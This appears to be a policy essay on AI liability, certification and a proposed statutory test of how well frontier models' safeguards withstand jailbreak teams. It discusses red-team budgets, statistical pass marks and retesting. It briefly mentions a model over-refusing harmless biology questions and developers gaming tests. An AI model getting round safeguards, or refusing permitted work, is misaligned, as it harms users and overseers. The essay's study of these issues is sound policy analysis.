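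### Narrow scopes and protection for companies

Even an honest assessment can miss important harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed schemes could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

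A narrow assessment is less of a problem in court if the legal protection covers only the risks assessed. Under the Ohio bill, a developer verified only for biological risks could still face an ordinary lawsuit over a cyberattack. But customers might take the certificate as approval of the whole product.

The early version of SB 813 is the clearest example of a shield that favored companies. Opponents, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, described a hypothetical case in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would have had a complete defense even if the attorney general had already begun removing its certifier's designation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee complained that the bill would have given developers little reason to do more than certification required.

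TechNet objected to later versions for a different reason. It told legislators that California's standards, Ohio's bill and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5 could leave developers with several incompatible sets of best practices. Ball would prefer to solve this with a federal system. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further than any of the voluntary schemes by requiring the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers twice a year.

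Supporters of SB 813 argued that somebody has to decide who is competent to test AI systems. The Alliance for Secure AI told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no reliable standards for testers existed, and that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. This is a good argument for licensing verifiers and letting them update their methods, but not for taking away an injured person's right to sue. California ended up with the verifiers but not the liability shield.

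The conditional safe harbors in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) are a middle position. They exclude bad faith and certain serious cases. The exclusion for serious cases would answer part of the objection about the drone, but neither exclusion would necessarily help someone who suffers a smaller harm from a model if its developer was honest and its auditor undemanding.

Any scheme that measures results also has to measure the right ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but that reliable AI evaluations are notoriously difficult to build. A court should therefore be able to question a certificate even when the certifier did everything its plan required.

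### Auditors under the White House accord

Six AI companies are due to have outside auditors before most of these questions are settled. On September 29, 2026, they and the White House announced an accord in which AI developers promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31.

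Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who can serve as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor could review controls it had helped design. This gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter qualifications.

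The accord also calls for a committee of independent board members to oversee the auditors' findings and the company's response. That could stop managers from ignoring a bad report, but it would not help if the auditors had agreed to a scope that left out the weakest safeguards.

The accord sets no minimum level of protection against jailbreaks or any other attack. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Unless those standards include test results, an auditor could confirm that a company has a red team, a reporting procedure and a filter without finding out how long the filter withstands an attack.

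Auditors could do more without waiting for the government. Desai describes a new service from AICPA (the US accountants' association) and AIUC (an AI certification company) that combines a conventional review of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests would still miss some new jailbreaks, but they would happen four times as often as the yearly audits in Ball's framework.

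The accord is voluntary and does not change state tort law, so hiring an auditor does not shield any of the six companies from liability. They could still present the audits to a jury as evidence of reasonable care. In California, those audits might count as much as one by a state-designated verifier, because the new law lets the court decide how much weight to give either one.

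## Writing effectiveness into the law

The White House accord does not settle how long a safeguard must withstand an attack, so a legislature that wanted legal protection to depend on this would have to write a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published guidance for developers in 2025, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, that covers part of what such a test would need, but the legislature would still have to set the passing threshold. AISI asks developers to state which outcomes they want to prevent and which attackers they have in mind, collect evidence that their safeguards are sufficient, and plan how to reassess them after release.

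Companies' own safety frameworks contain few numbers that lawmakers could copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" rather than measurable quantities.

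The following clause on biological weapons is hypothetical, and its numbers are only for illustration.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Detailed help with biological weapons |
| Attackers | Ten experienced teams, each with 40 hours, $10,000 of computing and all published jailbreaks |
| Pass mark | No team finds a jailbreak that works on 75 percent of a hidden set of requests |
| Legitimate use | The model answers at least 90 percent of harmless questions written by biologists |
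| Tester | An independent organization that a regulator assigns |
| Retesting | Every six months, and after any major change to the model or its filters |
| New jailbreaks | The developer reports them within 3 days and fixes them within 14 |

### Which harms and which attackers

Each clause should cover one kind of harm, because FAR.AI found that a model can have strong safeguards against biological weapons and weak ones against explosives. The drafter also has to decide what counts as harmful help. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Under that wording, a developer could excuse an answer because it is already in a textbook, but not because a competitor's model would have given the same one.

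Any list of harms will have gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so both the companies and the legislature may fail to anticipate the next one. Ordinary negligence law should still apply to any harm that no clause covers.

The right attacker for the test depends on the harm. Experts with a 40-hour budget would be a poor stand-in for a distressed teenager who returns to a chatbot for months. They are a better choice for biological weapons, since a single expert can publish a jailbreak for others to use. The teams should start with every published jailbreak and be free to adapt them. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public attacks to work less well because developers block widely circulated ones. The budget includes computing because a team that uses AI to search for jailbreaks can try far more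 per hour than a team working by hand.

### What 1,000 failed attempts prove

A success rate is the simplest pass mark. Suppose a law protects a developer if testers can show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 3 in 1,000 attempts to break its safeguards would succeed. The testers make 1,000 independent attempts, and all of them fail. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is then about 3 in 1,000, so the safeguards just pass. FAR.AI's lower bounds rely on the same calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three.

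A developer could easily manipulate the result by repeating the test and submitting only its best run. One success in 1,000 attempts would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 1,000, and the safeguards would fail. But if the true success rate were 0.3 percent, each run would have about a 5 percent chance of no successes, and the developer would have a better than even chance of getting at least one such run in 14 tries. The law should therefore require testers to register each test in advance and report every result.

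The attempts also have to be independent. If the 1,000 attempts are 20 ideas with 50 minor variations each, testers may learn little more from them than from 20 attempts, and the upper bound on the share of ideas that work rises to about 14 percent. The bound applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled, and FAR.AI's expert succeeded far more often than its random search did.

A larger problem is that real attackers learn from failed attempts. A random guess at a lock's four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so the lock would pass a test of 1,000 random guesses about 90 percent of the time. But if a light comes on beside each correct digit, someone can try 0000, then 1111, and so on up to 8888, note which lights come on, and open the lock by the tenth try. The success rate of random guesses does not predict how long this person needs.

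Attackers can also learn from a model's responses, so their chance of success may change from one attempt to the next. When it does, there is no single success rate for the rule of three to limit. Timm and colleagues intend later versions of FAR.AI's standard to cover attackers who adapt.

The time or cost of bypassing a safeguard may be a better measure, because testers can learn as they go until their budget runs out. It is also easier to interpret, since a legislator can see the difference between AISI's bypass times of ten minutes and seven hours without knowing how many attempts the testers made.

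These measures have statistical limits too. If all ten teams in the example fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that another such team would succeed is 26 percent. Bringing it below 10 percent would take 29 teams, all of them failing. A strict pass mark would also reject some strong safeguards. If each team had only a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 40 percent of the time. The hours needed to break a safeguard depend heavily on the testers' skill, and attacks get easier as tools improve. The regulator would therefore need to keep the teams comparable and update the budget.

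### Legitimate users

The packaging test includes a panel of adults, and the clause likewise needs a separate mark for legitimate users. The example uses questions from biologists because over-refusal would burden them most.

The 90 percent mark would be hard to meet, since one Anthropic model answered only about 57 percent of SecureBio's harmless but borderline prompts in November. The regulator would have to select the harmless questions as carefully as the attacks, since clearly harmless ones would let an overcautious model pass. A developer could also offer verified researchers a less restricted version, but testers would then have to check how easily an impostor could get access.

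### Testers, retests and training to the test

As with certifiers, a regulator should assign the tester so that developers cannot look for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors define the measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation. Such a body could repeat some tests to find out which testers are too lenient.

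Developers will train their models to pass. The regulator can limit this by publishing the method and pass mark but keeping the requests secret. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in so many ways that a tester could draw a new sample for each test. Attackers use these techniques too, so a developer that prepared for all of them would gain some real protection. But its model might still be weak against a technique outside the collection, which is another reason to include teams that can invent their own attacks.

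*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Under the example clause, a pass could lapse if the developer changed the model's filters without a retest. A fixed expiry date, like the one in the SAFETY Act, would then apply only if nothing had ended the pass sooner. Automated tests could cover the time between full tests. At the price FAR.AI paid to search for jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, a weekly search would cost about $190,000 a year in queries.

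Pass marks also go out of date. A legislature could put the method in the statute and let an agency raise the mark each year. If the mark were tied to the industry average, it would update automatically, but developers could then all fall behind together. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risks relative to competitors. To prevent this, an agency could combine the industry average with a minimum that it can raise but not lower.

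### When someone finds a new jailbreak

If protection ended as soon as anyone found a jailbreak, developers would lose it so often that it would be worth very little. If it lasted until the next scheduled test, a developer could leave a published jailbreak working for months. The example gives the developer 14 days to fix the jailbreak. If it still worked after that, the developer would lose protection for harm involving that jailbreak but keep protection for other harm.

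Two weeks is probably realistic for some flaws, since OpenAI supplied new versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported its first findings. But that was before release, and other flaws may take longer to fix. The tester should also check close variants, because blocking one exact prompt is much easier than fixing the weakness behind it.

Developers also need a reason to look for jailbreaks. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks, and finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover those risks.

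The cost model shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a developer has only refusals, the shield protects it unless it is reckless, and its chance of paying for a harm without the shield (q) is 0.8. If it never tests its model and plaintiffs can never prove recklessness, it spends $2 million a year. If it tests the model, learns how weak the refusals are and does nothing, plaintiffs can prove recklessness and its expected cost rises to $34 million. Replacing the refusals with tested safeguards costs $20 million, so the developer spends least by not testing. If the law requires the test, the developer can no longer avoid learning how weak its refusals are, and tested safeguards become the cheapest choice.

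A developer could still run a required test halfheartedly, so the law should also make it less risky to report flaws honestly. If the developer reports and fixes a flaw on time, the law could bar plaintiffs from using the report to prove recklessness or obtain punitive damages. Victims should still be able to recover compensation. In the model, two weeks of ordinary liability costs a developer whose only safeguard is refusals about $1.2 million in expected damages, which is unlikely to deter many reports. A published jailbreak could make harm more likely during those two weeks, but that would also give the developer a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

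People outside the company who test a model need a different kind of protection, because attacking it without permission can break its terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices, and the protection should not leave a gap in liability.

### Three ways to use the result

A law could reward a developer for passing the test, penalize it for failing, or adjust its liability according to its score. The best choice depends on how demanding the test is.

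Passing FAR.AI's Minimal Standard does not make a model secure, but according to Timm and colleagues, failing it shows that the model lacks state-of-the-art security. It is much easier to identify defenses every developer should already have than to define how much protection is enough. A minimum standard is therefore better evidence against a developer that fails than for one that passes.

Suppose the cost model includes another option, safeguards that only just meet a minimum standard. They cost $8 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm to 3 percent. The figures for refusals and tested safeguards stay the same. Under the penalty, failing the standard doubles the developer's chance of paying for a harm, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

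| Rule | Cheapest choice if q is 0.3 | Cheapest choice if q is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Refusals only | Tested safeguards |
| Passing brings full immunity | Minimum safeguards | Minimum safeguards |
| Failing doubles the chance of paying | Minimum safeguards | Tested safeguards |

Immunity and the penalty both help when liability is weak. When liability is strong, immunity leads the developer to replace tested safeguards with the minimum, and expected harm rises from $10 million to $30 million a year. The penalty avoids this because a developer that passes still faces ordinary liability, so it has a reason to do better than the minimum. A law that rewards passing needs a much harder test, such as one that only tested safeguards can meet.

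US tort law already has a similar asymmetry. Courts usually treat following a safety rule as only the minimum, but often treat breaking one as negligence in itself. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would apply the same idea to AI by treating a product that breaks a safety rule as defective, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). A minimum standard could help courts decide what "reasonable" means.

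A penalty must also be fair to developers, since a grader can mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

A sliding scale avoids making the legal outcome depend on whether a team breaks the safeguards in hour 39 or hour 41. The score could determine the burden of proof. A developer with the weakest safeguards might have to prove that it took reasonable care, while someone suing a developer with the strongest might need clear and convincing evidence of carelessness. A few broad bands would be enough, because scores are too uncertain for fine distinctions.

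The score could instead set a damages cap. Suppose q is 0.8, the cap is $800 million for minimum safeguards and $400 million for tested ones, and there is no cap for refusals alone. The developer's yearly cost is then $27.2 million with minimum safeguards and $23.2 million with tested ones, so it chooses the tested ones. If the cap for minimum safeguards were $500 million, the yearly cost with them would fall to $20 million and the developer would choose them instead. The cap for minimum safeguards therefore cannot be too low. A cap would also leave victims of the worst disasters with the largest uncompensated losses, whereas a change in the burden of proof would let some of them recover everything.

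### Small developers and open weights

A test costs money whether or not the developer passes. At $500 an hour, the ten teams in the example would cost $300,000 including computing, or $600,000 a year for two tests. That is 3 percent of what tested safeguards cost in the model, but it could be a serious burden for a startup.

An exemption based only on company size would be risky, because a small company can release a model capable of serious harm. The law could instead exempt models that cannot provide dangerous help even without safeguards, and public funds could pay for small developers' tests. A business that builds on another company's model could rely on that company's test results as long as it left the safeguards in place.

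Open-weight models are harder to accommodate, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Testers should therefore remove them too, and perhaps train the model further, before checking whether it can provide dangerous help. A model might pass because its developer removed the relevant training data or because it was not capable enough.

The 14-day deadline would not work either, because the developer cannot update copies that other people control. Supporters of open models could object that these rules would deny open models a benefit available to closed ones, even though researchers and small businesses gain a great deal from open weights. A court can consider those gains in a negligence case, and an open-weight developer that did not qualify for a shield would be no worse off than it is now. But the gains are not evidence that a safeguard works, so they do not justify an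 easier test.

### The case for no shield

A legislature could avoid all this drafting by leaving developers liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Yet *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil warned that current law could leave no one liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

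Strict liability would remove the need to define reasonable care. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm that their models cause, however careful the developers were. Harm would qualify if it involved at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill is almost the reverse of Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over disasters of about this size.

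The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards in place. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is held by a few companies. This is a strong argument against presence tests, which would make that evidence even harder for victims to get.

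Several provisions address problems that a shield would make worse. If more than one frontier developer contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, so one company's insolvency would matter less. Developers could not pass the cost to their customers by contract. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. Deployers, end users and universities would be exempt unless affiliated with the developer.

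In the cost model, a wealthy developer that was certain to pay for harm would choose tested safeguards even without an official test. It could also look for cheaper ways to prevent harm that a regulator had not considered. But the bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so the threat of liability would have less effect on a company that could not pay. It is also unclear how the bill would apply to a jailbreak. The developer could not defend itself by saying that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but the bill does not say whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation. If courts accepted the user's crime as a defense, they might have to examine the quality of the safeguards.

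Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act takes a similar approach at the federal level. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the discussion draft on October 7, 2026. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The announcement focuses on harm caused by AI agents, so the draft may be less useful to someone injured by a person who got instructions from a jailbroken chatbot.

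Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because negligence is more sensitive to the benefits AI brings to people other than its developers and customers. A developer that pays for every catastrophe but collects only part of the benefit might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan also thinks that no change to liability rules can adequately fix developers' incentive to avoid investigating risks, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before anyone gets hurt.

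That supports mandatory testing, but not a shield. A legislature could require the test in the example and let injured people use the result in court, without giving developers anything in return. The best reason to offer protection is that it might persuade developers to accept a harder test than legislators could otherwise pass. The protection is worth more to developers if they would otherwise face strong liability. The bargain could also include a no-fault compensation fund, which Haykel calls the "net," so that victims would not bear the cost.

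### The case for a presence test

Presence tests have advantages. A startup can meet one without hiring ten teams of experts, and a judge can apply one without understanding how a filter works. They give developers the certainty that current law lacks. Where the threat of lawsuits is weak, they can also lead developers to add refusals when they would otherwise have done nothing, as happened in part of the cost model.

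Published documents also help outsiders. Stelling and colleagues could compare 12 companies only because the companies had published their frameworks. They calculated that a company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so critics and customers have specific improvements to ask for. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. But their scores measure what companies promised, not whether the companies kept those promises or whether the safeguards worked.

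None of these benefits depends on immunity. California and Illinois already require large developers to publish safety frameworks without protecting them from negligence claims. A legislature that wants to reward smaller developers for publishing voluntarily could pay for their first red-team test or let a jury consider the documents as evidence of care. The case for liability protection is stronger when no one can yet test a safeguard reliably, but the protection should still expire on a fixed date so that developers have a reason to help create a test rather than delay one.
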